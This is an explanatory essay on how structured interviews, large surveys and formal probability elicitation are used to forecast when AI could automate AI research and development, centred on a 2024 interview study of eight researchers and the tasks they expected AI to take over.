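# Using structured expert interviews to forecast the automation of AI research and development

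## Why interview researchers about the automation of their own work?

In AI research and development (AI R&D), researchers and engineers build AI systems by planning studies, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Forecasters want to know when AI could do this work. They can investigate this by interviewing researchers individually about what they do on an ordinary day, which of those activities AI could take over, and what would follow if an AI system passed a particular test. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reported eight such interviews for the research institute Epoch AI, and other groups have since conducted their own.

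The date matters because automating AI research could create a feedback loop. *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, describes a loop in which AI systems would take on more of the research as they improve, and the research would in turn yield better systems. Automating car welding creates no such loop, because welding robots do not design better robots. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the loop could keep accelerating and lead to extremely fast progress. In their analysis, much depends on the returns to software research, which is roughly whether doubling the research effort more or less than doubles the performance of the software. They also consider two things that could slow the loop, the computing power that researchers need to discover better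 algorithms and the time it takes to train each new system.

Some acceleration has already happened. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's own use of AI in research. Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the data points, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI must have sped up research work by much more than double to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Forecasters should therefore worry that a researcher who truthfully reports working twice as fast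 may belong to a field that is moving only a little faster.

### Tasks and kinds of automation

Economists who study automation usually analyze it task by task. A *work task* is one activity within a job, such as debugging a crashed training run in AI research. This choice of unit matters because technology seldom eliminates an occupation all at once. Secretaries and software engineers still exist, but they do quite different work from their predecessors.

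In a 2023 review for Epoch AI, Owen and Besiroglu distinguish three ways AI can change a task. Under *full automation*, AI does the whole task without a person, such as finding the fault in a crashed run, correcting the code and restarting the run. Under *partial automation*, AI helps a person do the task faster or better, as when a coding assistant suggests the next few lines and the researcher decides whether to keep them. *Deskilling* lowers the skill the task requires, so that a first-year student can write the fast, low-level code that used to need a specialist. These effects can overlap. In one study that Owen and Besiroglu cite, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14%, mainly by helping the weaker ones, while the best agents saw no significant benefit.

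A simple example shows the difference between partial and full automation. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half planning and interpreting results. If an assistant doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes three quarters of a week. If AI takes over the coding entirely, the work takes half a week, and better coding tools can't shorten it further because only planning and interpretation remain. Owen and Besiroglu argue more generally that tasks that resist automation become more important as AI automates the others.

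An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor. For example, an agent given a description of an experiment writes the code, starts the run, reads the error messages and tries again. An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do. For example, a researcher might give an agent a program with a known bug and check whether the agent fixes it. A *benchmark* is a reusable evaluation with a fixed score. *Compute* is the computing power available for training models and running experiments. Both a researcher and an agent would have to wait for free processors, so code that is ready on Monday may not run until Thursday.

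### Three older ways of predicting automation

The oldest method in the Epoch AI review rates the features of tasks. In 2003, Autor and colleagues distinguished routine tasks, which a worker can do by following explicit rules, from non-routine ones, and predicted that computers would take over the routine tasks. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations could be fully automated with near-future technology. They used nine skill ratings, such as manual dexterity and originality, to extend the answers to all other occupations, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues reworked the same scores, assuming that machines replace tasks within jobs, and the share at high risk fell to 9% for the OECD countries. Most of that drop came from analyzing tasks instead of whole occupations, not from new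 information about what machines could do.

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues tried to be more exact than earlier raters by asking whether a system like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes. Human raters and GPT-4 largely agreed in their answers.

Another approach compares texts instead of collecting opinions. Webb (2019) extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looked for the same pairs in the task descriptions in O\*NET, a large American database of occupations. Tasks with more overlap were considered more "exposed". The method is easy to repeat with new patents, but it captures only what inventors have already patented, and Webb's patents predate the current generation of AI.

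Finally, forecasters can ask experts for dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 203 people at three machine learning conferences in 2018. The typical respondent thought that AI could already do about 20% of human tasks and would be able to do about 60% in ten years. Answers for the ten-year figure ranged from 10% to 100%.

Owen and Besiroglu compared several of the ratings, occupation by occupation, and found that those designed for AI barely agree. In the best-matched pair, one measure accounts for 8% of the variation in the other, and the rest show no correlation. Owen estimates that ratings and patents explain perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages during earlier waves of automation. That is a weak record, though a low figure was to be expected because wages change for many reasons besides automation, and the earlier waves consisted mostly of ordinary software and industrial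 robots. The evidence about AI in particular is slightly better. Using job advertisements, Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms with more exposed work hired more AI specialists and fewer people for the exposed roles. This result held under three of the ratings, though it was more robust under some than others.

Ratings and patent scores have two problems that matter more for a forecast of AI R&D than a weak correlation. First, they carry no dates. They rank tasks as more or less exposed, and a ranking can't be used to estimate the year in which AI could take over half the hours that go into building a leading language model. Second, they cover the entire economy, and so treat AI research coarsely. Eloundou and colleagues, for instance, rated mathematicians and blockchain engineers as highly exposed, but found that jobs that rely on science and critical thinking were less exposed than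 others. An AI researcher both writes programs and does science. A single score for the occupation averages over the differences between these tasks, which a forecaster would want to see. This is one reason Epoch AI has since drawn up a list of over sixty tasks for AI research alone.

### Asking thousands of researchers for a date

Surveys yield dates, and they can ask specifically about AI research. Katja Grace leads the best-known ones at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered, 21% of those the team contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, conducted in October 2023. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and 2,778 people (15%) took part, making it the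 largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

The team asked when machines would be able to do all human work better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about every *task*, but not until 2116 when it was about every *occupation*. Yet an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than sixty years, so it isn't a quirk of one sample.

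A subtler change of wording also moved the dates. Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while others were given years and asked for probabilities. On the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. In the journal version of the paper, from October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also report asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered during their career, then extrapolating linearly to a date. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the question about occupations.

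Analysts also have to derive a figure such as 2047 from respondents' answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Owen notes that individual answers about the automation of AI research itself range from years to centuries. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the question people in the 2023 survey skipped most often was when the job of "AI researcher" would become automatable, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

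The researchers were split on the feedback loop. Grace and colleagues presented them with the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

These survey results are now dated. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need about 12 years before it could replicate a high-quality machine learning paper, and 19 before it could research and write one. AISI reports that three years later, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Grace ran a fourth wave of the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025.

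More recent answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others every month. The panel includes "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the November and December 2025 wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on a benchmark of hard programming problems. In the same wave, the institute found that AI's benchmark scores had generally exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact. Frequent surveys can track such shifts in opinion well, but they are less good at explaining them.

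### What an interview can add

Grace and colleagues do not know why tasks and occupations produce such different dates, but they have some guesses. Two of these came from test respondents, who took the questionnaire while the team was preparing it and said aloud what they thought the questions meant. The 2,778 completed forms could not have shown how people understood the questions. The test respondents' comments suggested that people may picture physical labour when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, and that some may answer when employers would *adopt* the machines, although the question is only about when the machines would be *able* to do the work.

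Interviews can reveal why researchers' forecasts differ. Suppose one researcher expects AI research to be automated by 2030 and another by 2060. They may disagree about how soon an agent will debug reliably. They may agree on that but disagree about whether an agent that needs supervision counts as automation. Or they may agree on both but disagree about whether a shortage of compute would leave the agent idle. A survey would record the same thirty-year gap in each case, but an interviewer can ask for the reason. The reason affects what to do next, because a good evaluation could settle the disagreement about debugging but not the one about what counts as automation.

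Owen set out to describe the tasks of AI research in detail, find out why researchers' predictions diverge, and collect their opinions of the evaluations then under development. Group discussion can serve a similar purpose. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the assumptions behind the participants' disagreements and the evidence that might help resolve them.

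Surveys, semi-structured interviews and formal expert elicitations are easily confused, partly because all three involve asking experts questions. A survey puts the same fixed questions to many people, usually in writing, and counts or averages the answers. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a fixed list of topics and questions but may follow up freely on whatever the person says. A formal expert elicitation follows a set procedure to obtain numerical probabilities or estimates from experts. In practice, the methods overlap. Grace's questionnaire asks for probabilities, as an elicitation would, and METR (2025) called its exercise a pilot survey, though its purpose was to elicit forecasts. METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.

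Eight interviews cannot establish what share of the profession holds a view, and 2,778 questionnaires come much closer. Interviewing researchers also doesn't make them good forecasters. A researcher may describe a week of debugging accurately and still be wrong by ten years about when a machine will do it. Grace and colleagues concede that experts in a subject have often predicted its future poorly, and that their own respondents have, as far as they know, no special skill at predicting it.

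## How does an interview that moves from the working day to a specific evaluation work?

Owen asked researchers to describe their work before asking for any predictions, because they know more about their work than about the future. Each of the eight interviews lasted an hour and followed the same plan, which Owen includes in an appendix with a time range for each part.

| Part | Minutes | What happens |
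|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 5 | The interviewer explains the context, the structure and the terms |
| The work | 10–20 | What do you do on a typical day? What do the key tasks involve? |
| Predictions | 10–20 | Which of your tasks are especially open, or closed, to automation in the next five years? Why, and what would the impact be? |
| Two prepared evaluations | 20–40 | How much time would you save if AI could do tasks like this? How well does the test represent the real task, and how would you improve it? |
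| Evaluations in general | 5–20 | Which other tasks would you test? How would you detect AI speeding up AI R&D? |

The shortest times for each part add up to 50 minutes and the longest to 105, so an interviewer with an hour has ten minutes to spare. If all ten go to the prepared evaluations, that part lasts 30 minutes, not the 40 the plan allows. If a participant talks about the working day for the full 20 minutes, every later part has to be kept to its shortest time. The interviewer will mostly have to cut follow-up questions, which are the main advantage of an interview over a questionnaire. Owen also saved time by not prompting participants about the debugging evaluation if they had already brought up debugging, so Owen's count of who thought automated debugging would help may combine reactions to one particular bug with remarks about debugging in general.

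### From the working day to the predictions

The preamble defines terms so that participants don't disagree merely because they understand "automation" differently. But a preamble can also reveal what the interviewer is looking for. Someone who learns in the first minute that the study is about AI speeding up AI research may start searching for examples. Owen lists the preamble's topics but not its wording, so another team can't check whether the wording could have influenced participants in this way.

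Asking about a typical day gives Owen a list of tasks in the researcher's own terms and a rough idea of how long they take. Owen's participants have then just described their own jobs, whereas respondents to a survey that asks when AI will automate the job of "AI researcher" must each imagine what the job involves. An open question can also reveal work that a prepared list would omit. One participant, for example, kept a big spreadsheet of planned training runs and spent part of the working week filling it in.

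A typical day is a composite, though, and it can leave out important work that happens only occasionally. A researcher may choose a new project three times a year or lose two weeks to a hardware fault, and these events may never come up unless the interviewer asks about them.

When the interviewer turns to predictions, the five-year horizon keeps participants from unknowingly answering for different dates. It also hides some disagreements. A researcher who expects a reliable AI debugger in six years and another who never expects one can both say no. The follow-up question "why?" reveals the difference, but it is one of the easier questions to drop when time is short.

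The order of the questions can also bias the answers. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has spent much of his career eliciting judgements from scientists, warns of two relevant habits in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. People judge how probable something is partly by how easily examples come to mind (*availability*), and when they start from a first value and adjust it, they usually adjust too little (*anchoring*). A participant who has just spent ten minutes describing bugs will find it easy to name debugging as a job for AI. All eight participants concentrated on software engineering in their predictions. They may have been right to, since engineering fills much of their time, but having just described their work may also have influenced their answers.

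Participants' earlier predictions could anchor their answers about the evaluations. A participant who has predicted that AI will help only a little might be asked, fifteen minutes later, what would follow if an agent could implement experiments by itself. They could say it would do half the job without contradicting themselves, because the question is conditional, but that answer may feel like a retraction. The two participants with the most pessimistic predictions did expect less from an AI that passed the evaluations. Owen reads this as a real disagreement about how useful such an AI would be, but a wish to sound consistent would produce the same pattern. An interviewer could test for this by discussing the evaluations first with half the participants, although with four people in each group only a very large effect would show.

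### Two tests that the interviewer chose

Owen took both evaluations from work then in progress on tests for AI agents. In one, the agent receives a language model's code and trained parameters, replaces the model's attention with a sparse version, trains the altered model a little further and measures its performance. *Attention* is the part of a language model that relates each word in a text to the others, and *sparse attention* saves compute by comparing only some pairs of words. In the other evaluation, the agent has to find a concurrency error in code written for Nvidia's chips. Such errors arise when operations running at the same time interfere with each other, for instance when one reads data before another has finished writing it.

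Owen chose these evaluations for two reasons. Although simplified, they resemble real research tasks more closely than the prize competitions used in many older tests do. They were also too hard for the AI systems of mid-2024 but much easier than solving an open research problem.

With a concrete test to refer to, the interviewer can ask what a given ability would change without first settling when AI will have it. This also guards against a common confusion, in which two people argue about the importance of "automated coding" while picturing quite different systems. Some vagueness remains, because Owen asks how much time participants would save if AI could automate "tasks like this", and people can read that phrase narrowly or broadly. An agent that can only swap one kind of attention mechanism for another would save very little time, while one that can carry out any well-defined experiment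 would save a great deal. Participants' answers ranged from a few hours in a project of several months to 60% of their time, and part of that spread may come from how they read the phrase.

The interviewer's choice of tests also sets the subject of the interview. Both of Owen's tests are engineering tasks, and neither involves picking a research question or making sense of a surprising result. Participants who spend half an hour on them may come to think that engineering is what matters for automation. The interviewer ends with general questions about which other tasks participants would test and whether they would set up such a project differently, which gives them a chance to object. Five participants said they would measure how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, instead of testing agents that work alone. Owen would have missed this criticism of the approach behind both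 tests without the general questions, but they are also the part most likely to be cut to five minutes if the interview runs late.

### Participants, funding and analysis

Owen invited researchers and research engineers who had published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or had similar experience. They also had to have worked on new architectures or algorithms, improving models after their main training, or building large models. Owen found them through recent publications, existing professional contacts and referrals. Contacts and referrals reach busy people quickly, but those people may share an interest in forecasting AI that most of their colleagues lack. Owen doesn't say how many people declined.

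Four of the eight interviewees had helped develop large language models, either at leading companies or on prominent open-source projects. Three of these four worked mainly on training, and one on evaluating finished models. The other four researched post-training improvements, architectures and algorithms, or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Three of the eight came from large AI companies (though one or more may have just left), two came from open-source efforts, two were graduate students and one worked at a start-up. Two of the eight mostly managed others, and managers typically do much less debugging in a day than students do.

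Morgan advises choosing experts to cover the range of responsible opinion in a field rather than to represent the field proportionally. Owen's criteria ensured that participants worked on different things, but not that they held different opinions. The participants still turned out to disagree widely.

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, funded the study, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The institute was developing evaluations at the time, which probably explains why they take up the largest share of the hour-long interview. There is no sign that the funder influenced the conclusions, but a funder with different interests might have wanted more time spent on the working day.

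Owen used *thematic analysis*, which means labelling passages and grouping the labels into recurring themes. Owen first labelled the answers to each question, participant by participant, and then went back over the material to include the follow-up questions. This produced summary statements with counts, such as how many participants expected AI mostly to assist them. Participants didn't choose from set answers as they might in a survey, so Owen decided which remarks amounted to "somewhat optimistic" and which to "extremely optimistic". Owen doesn't report having a second person label the answers independently or asking participants whether they agreed with their label.

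The printed quotations are also lightly edited. Owen removed fillers such as "um", repetitions, and modifiers such as "very", and marked longer omissions with square brackets. These edits are harmless for most purposes, but removing "very" can change a forecast from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and readers can't tell where this happened. Several quotations still contain "very", so Owen didn't remove it everywhere.

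### Asking about the last crash instead of a typical day

People have long interviewed workers about their jobs for other reasons, such as writing training courses or designing equipment. Job analysts list the duties of a position. Cognitive task analysts also try to find out what a person has to know and notice to perform those duties.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a template for interviewing someone about a recent case. The interviewer asks what problem the person last dealt with, when it was, what they were trying to achieve and what they did, step by step. The interviewer then turns the story into a timeline and goes over it with the person, who corrects it and fills gaps. They go through the timeline again, entry by entry, and the interviewer asks what information the person used and where it came from. The template is a short version of the Critical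 Decision Method, which Gary Klein and two colleagues developed in 1988 in a project with fire commanders. That method applies the same kind of probing to real events that were out of the ordinary and required expert decisions.

Asking about a specific incident would change the answers Owen's interviewer gets. A researcher describing a typical day might say that debugging takes "a couple of hours". Asked about the last training run that crashed, the same researcher might recall that reading the error message took a minute, that reproducing the crash took until Thursday, and that a colleague then recognized the cause from a similar fault the year before. The second account is far more useful to a forecaster because it separates a step that an agent could do in 2024, reading the message, from one that relied on a colleague's memory, which the agent had no access to.

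Experts often rely on knowledge that nobody writes down. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the buildings in the city centre were visible. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. This rule would not appear in any official procedure, and an expert describing a typical day might not mention it either.

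Hoffman also advises interviewers to read the available documents first. In a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, asking "What is limestone?" would have wasted the expert's time. An interviewer of AI researchers has only ten spare minutes, and so has even more reason to learn beforehand what sparse attention is.

Asking about recent cases also has weaknesses. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to a closely related method from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), lists reliance on memory, questionable reliability and reluctance among people who feel their performance is being judged. A single case may also be unusual, and one memorable crash can't show how many hours a year go into crashes. Hoffman recommends the short walkthrough mainly for learning about a field and building rapport with the participant, not for measuring how people spend their time. A sensible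 compromise would be to go through the last full working day in detail and then ask how it differed from the days around it.

### How formal elicitation produces a probability

Owen's plan doesn't require participants to give probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. Morgan reports that when the executive committee of a scientific board advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words, the lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 between members. If a small group of senior scientists can differ that much, two AI researchers who both call automated debugging "likely" may have very different probabilities in mind.

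Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked out a way of getting numbers in the 1970s. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, called it *probability encoding*, the process of extracting and quantifying a person's judgement about an uncertain quantity. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, describe the interview in five phases:

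1. **Motivating.** The interviewer explains the exercise and looks for reasons why the expert might shade the answer. Some experts fear that others will treat their forecast as a promise, for instance.
2. **Structuring.** The two agree on exactly what they are estimating. The definition is good enough if a clairvoyant could give the value without asking for clarification.
3. **Conditioning.** The interviewer brings out what the expert knows and tries to loosen anchors. One way is to name an extreme value, ask the expert to imagine that it has come true, and have them explain how.
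4. **Encoding.** The expert gives probabilities, usually by choosing between bets.
5. **Verifying.** The interviewer draws the answers as a curve and asks whether the expert believes it.

To encode the expert's judgment as probabilities, SRI's interviewers used a wheel with an orange and a blue sector. The expert says which is more likely, that next year's sales will stay below 1,400 units or that the pointer will stop on orange. The interviewer enlarges or shrinks the orange sector until the expert can't choose. The orange share of the wheel is then the expert's probability that sales will stay below 1,400. The interviewer repeats this for five to ten sales figures in no particular order, and keeps the plotted points out of sight so that the expert doesn't try to produce a smooth curve. The interviewer must not start with the most likely value, because the expert would anchor on it.

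Morgan, who also asks for the best estimate last, uses a drive to the airport to show the value of questioning an expert's extreme estimates. A colleague says the drive takes at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls that it once took an hour and led to a missed flight. After another question, the colleague raises the maximum to 65 minutes. The colleague had made the drive many times and still gave too narrow a range at first. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions between them, in which people were overconfident in the same way. No AI researcher has experienced the automation of AI research, so there is little reason to expect their first ranges to be any wider.

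Some elicitors also check how good each expert is at giving probabilities. In the *classical model*, which *Expert Elicitation* describes, experts answer calibration questions from their own field along with the questions of interest. The analyst knows the true answers to the calibration questions or, as Cooke (2020) notes, learns them after the interview. Experts score well if they are statistically accurate and informative, which roughly means that their ranges are narrow and contain the true values as often as they should. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who score better. Owen could have asked participants for a range for the top score on a coding benchmark three months later. The result would have shown who tends to be overconfident about AI progress in the short run. It is harder to know whether it would also apply to five-year predictions, because someone can follow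 the benchmarks closely and still misjudge how laboratories will use AI tools.

Reading the answers back to the experts would have been the easiest addition. In an example from the SRI manual, an expert estimates how many tanks a country will have in use in five years, and the answers imply that about 500 or about 1,100 is more likely than 800. The expert may see this as a mistake and revise the answers. But the expert may instead explain that the number depends on whether the tank works only in the desert or also in the tropics, in which case the two peaks reflect a condition that nobody had mentioned. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, also includes feeding the distributions back to experts as a standard step. It identifies the resources needed to do formal elicitation well as the method's main weakness.

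Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) raises the more basic concern that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to make informed predictions. In his talk, Morgan adds that this doubt should grow as questions move from natural science towards the behaviour of people and societies. The automation of AI research depends on both. Whether an agent can fix a certain class of bug is partly a technical question, while whether a laboratory will let it work on an expensive training run depends on managers, budgets and trust. If a participant lacks the expertise to judge either question, a probability wheel can't supply it.

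### One question in two styles

Suppose a participant has just said that a crashed training run took up most of the week. An interviewer following Owen's plan might ask:

> Could AI do that kind of debugging for you in the next five years? Why, or why not? If it could, what would you do with the time?

A formal elicitor would need something like this:

> Take the last hundred bugs your team recorded before today. Five years from now, we give each of them to the best AI agent on public sale, along with the code as it stood and one working day. How many of its fixes would you accept without editing them?

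The elicitor would first ask the participant for a very low and a very high number, rather than a best guess, and for an explanation of how the result could fall outside that range. The bets would come next, with the middle value last. At the end the elicitor might say, "You have given one chance in ten that the agent fixes fewer than 30, and one in ten that it fixes more than 95. Would you bet at those odds?"

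The second question is clumsy because it has to pass the clairvoyant test. For example, it specifies today's bugs because, by the time the question is resolved, agents may be fixing easy bugs before anyone records them. The agents' success rate on the recorded bugs could then fall even as automation advanced. The team would also have to keep its fixes private, or the agent might have seen them in training.

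The specific question gives the forecaster an answer that can be scored in five years. Answers to the looser question can't be scored, but they may bring out something the elicitor never thought to ask about, such as a researcher who would refuse even a correct fix without understanding it. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends formal methods for qualitative issues too, including the assumptions behind a model. But the elicitor still has to decide what to ask about before asking for probabilities, and interviews like Owen's are a good way to decide.

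Doing both in one sitting is difficult. Staël von Holstein and Matheson say a typical encoding interview takes 30 to 90 minutes for a single quantity, and in about half of cases the preparation takes longer than the encoding. Owen's ten spare minutes would allow a rough version with low, middle and high values. The SRI manual warns against relying on that, because three numbers can look consistent even when the expert's range is much too narrow.

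## Which parts of their work did researchers expect AI to take over?

All eight researchers in Owen's 2024 study expected automation over the next five years to centre on engineering work, such as coding and debugging, rather than coming up with hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about how much of the engineering AI would do and whether that would speed up research much. Most stressed that they had low confidence in their predictions.

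### The research cycle

Owen divides the participants' work into four steps: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, by Huang, Vora and colleagues, had already described scientific experimentation in the same way. The interviews added detail about what researchers do within each step, but the steps themselves did not come from the interviews. Owen identifies the participants only by number, from P1 to P8.

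Creating hypotheses involves two kinds of planning. In *high-level planning*, a researcher looks for a problem worth working on. P1 described spending a lot of time working out which problem was important and where there was room for progress. *Detailed planning* turns the idea into experiments. P4 would write down a claim, such as that a change will improve some measure by a certain amount, and then look for an experiment that would have one outcome if the claim were true and a distinct one if it were false.

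Designing experiments includes writing the code for them. In *prototype engineering*, the researcher builds a first working version. P3 starts with a very simple baseline and gradually adds complexity. *Performance engineering* makes existing code run faster or use less memory. P8 first makes sure that a program is correct, then times it to find what is slow. P5's example of *debugging* was a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) that failed to load from an outside software library. P5 would first try the checkpoint on a single machine, check that the model trained as expected, and then add complications one at a time.

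Running experiments also has two parts. *Organizing distributed training* means dividing the available machines among jobs and getting the jobs to run on them. P4, who kept the spreadsheet of planned runs, also had to consult the documentation for the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. *Monitoring training runs* means watching for failures. P5 launches a batch of experiments and then makes sure that no hardware fault or error stops any of them midway.

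Finally, in *analyzing results*, researchers work out what the experiments mean. P2 looks through a model's test results for weaknesses, and might find that one recurring behavior causes most of the model's errors on a subtask where it scores 50%.

Researchers move back and forth between these steps. Suppose a researcher is writing a prototype of a new model architecture and gets a strange result. Before finishing the prototype, they have to form a hypothesis about the cause, test it with an experiment and analyze the outcome. Owen calls the workflow *recursive* because a small research cycle can run inside a larger one. Sometimes the small cycle changes the larger one, for instance when the strange result comes from a flaw in the original idea rather than a coding mistake.

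This recursion makes it hard to automate one task in isolation. P5's checkpoint problem counts as debugging, but solving it meant forming hypotheses and testing them one by one. An agent that debugs well must therefore be able to form narrow hypotheses. Its task is easier than choosing a research project, because it can rerun the code to check whether a hypothesis was right.

### Planning takes little time but matters a great deal

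Six participants emphasized the importance of planning and hypothesis creation. P3 said the choice of topic has "such high leverage" because an unimportant topic makes the rest of the project unimportant. Yet participants' descriptions suggest planning takes little dedicated time. Owen couldn't say how little, because researchers also plan while they read other people's work and design experiments.

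All eight researchers said engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging for something as complex as UL2, a method for training language models.

The contrast matters because forecasters often count hours. If planning took one day out of twenty and AI did everything else, the researcher would save nineteen days, but a badly chosen topic would still waste the whole project. But faster engineering could make the choice less important. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take has less need to pick the best one in advance, provided there is enough compute to test all ten.

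### Which tasks looked easier to automate

Owen combined the participants' comments into a rating for each task:

| Step | Task | Automation | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and novel ideas |
| | Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving; the work takes a lot of time |
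| | Performance engineering | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability; partial automation would help |
| | Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to verify; even fixing simple or familiar errors is valuable |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training | Unclear | AI's training data lack many of the details, which may or may not be a major obstacle |
| | Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability; the work takes a lot of time |
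| Analyzing results | Analyzing results | Harder | Needs high reliability and deep reasoning about new situations |

Owen derived these ratings from answers to open questions, and some of them are based on very few participants. For example, only two participants described organizing runs and monitoring them as different kinds of work, yet Owen rates one as unclear and the other as easier.

Some of the reasons concern how useful automation would be rather than how easy. Coding takes a lot of time, which is a good reason to want AI to do it but doesn't make it any easier for AI. The same applies to the value of fixing simple bugs. Debugging still deserves its rating, since a researcher can often check a fix by running the code. The argument for prototype engineering is weaker because it relies on the expectation that coding assistants will keep improving.

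Participants disagreed about how much of detailed planning follows a formula. It is a borderline case because research groups already delegate some of it, with a senior researcher supplying the idea and a student working out the experiments. An agent could perhaps work from the same description the student gets, but the student may fill in a lot that the senior researcher didn't mention.

Conventional software, as well as AI, can automate monitoring. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers usually restarted interrupted training jobs by hand because the existing software frameworks couldn't recover automatically. Meta's engineers had far less to do by hand. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training their largest model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, including 419 unexpected interruptions, and only three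 of the 466 required significant manual intervention. P1's description of "babysitting training runs" as very labour-intensive may therefore have reflected the tools P1 had as well as the difficulty of the task.

Even at Meta, some faults were hard to find. A chip that still works but has become slow can hold up thousands of others, and the engineers had to build tools to narrow down which chips might be responsible. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), who roughly follow Owen's workflow, write that monitoring large runs relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that there is still little data on how well AI can help. At OpenAI, at least, monitoring was among researchers' uses of agents that grew notably between January and August 2026, while high-level planning remained a minimal share (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

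### What they expected within five years

Owen sorts the participants into three groups. Two participants were pessimistic and thought that AI would help with the easier parts of software engineering but contribute little to research. P1 argued that few people were trying to get AI to find the simplest truth in messy data, and that predicting the next piece of text, as language models learn to do, was far from that ability. P1 thought this ability would unlock research, mathematics and top-quality software engineering, so progress in routine coding did not suggest that AI would go on to master them.

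Four researchers were somewhat optimistic. They expected AI assistants to keep improving, but few tasks to become fully automated. Typical predictions were a better version of the widely used coding assistant Copilot and tools that check code for common mistakes. P4 thought the main effect would be faster coding, and considered this important because coding takes so much of people's time.

The remaining two were extremely optimistic. They expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's description in ordinary language. P7 imagined people talking to a huge model that would manage the code, run the experiments and perhaps manage the next training run. Owen infers from how these two later described their time that such agents could automate half or more of their current work.

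Owen writes that six participants were optimistic about automating AI R&D, and that six expected AI mostly to assist them and not to fully automate any significant task. The four somewhat optimistic participants belong to both groups, so reporting either count without the other could mislead readers.

P1 also estimated that AI that only helps a person do the work would bring an improvement of at most 20 to 50%, and called even that "pretty optimistic". A researcher who was 50% more productive would finish five days' work in three and a third days. If agents took over half the work entirely, the low end of what the two most optimistic participants imagined, the researcher's own part would take two and a half days, saving less than one additional day a week.

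The larger disagreement is about whether agents will be able to work without a person. An assistant saves time only while somebody is using it, but a laboratory could run hundreds of agents overnight. P1's ceiling does not apply to that case. P1 doubted that agents would speed up research in the near future, but said that AI replacing labour instead of complementing it might lead to a sudden and substantial acceleration.

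### What stood in the way

Participants identified five areas where AI was weak and would have to improve. The questions were open-ended, so participants who didn't mention a weakness may still have considered it serious.

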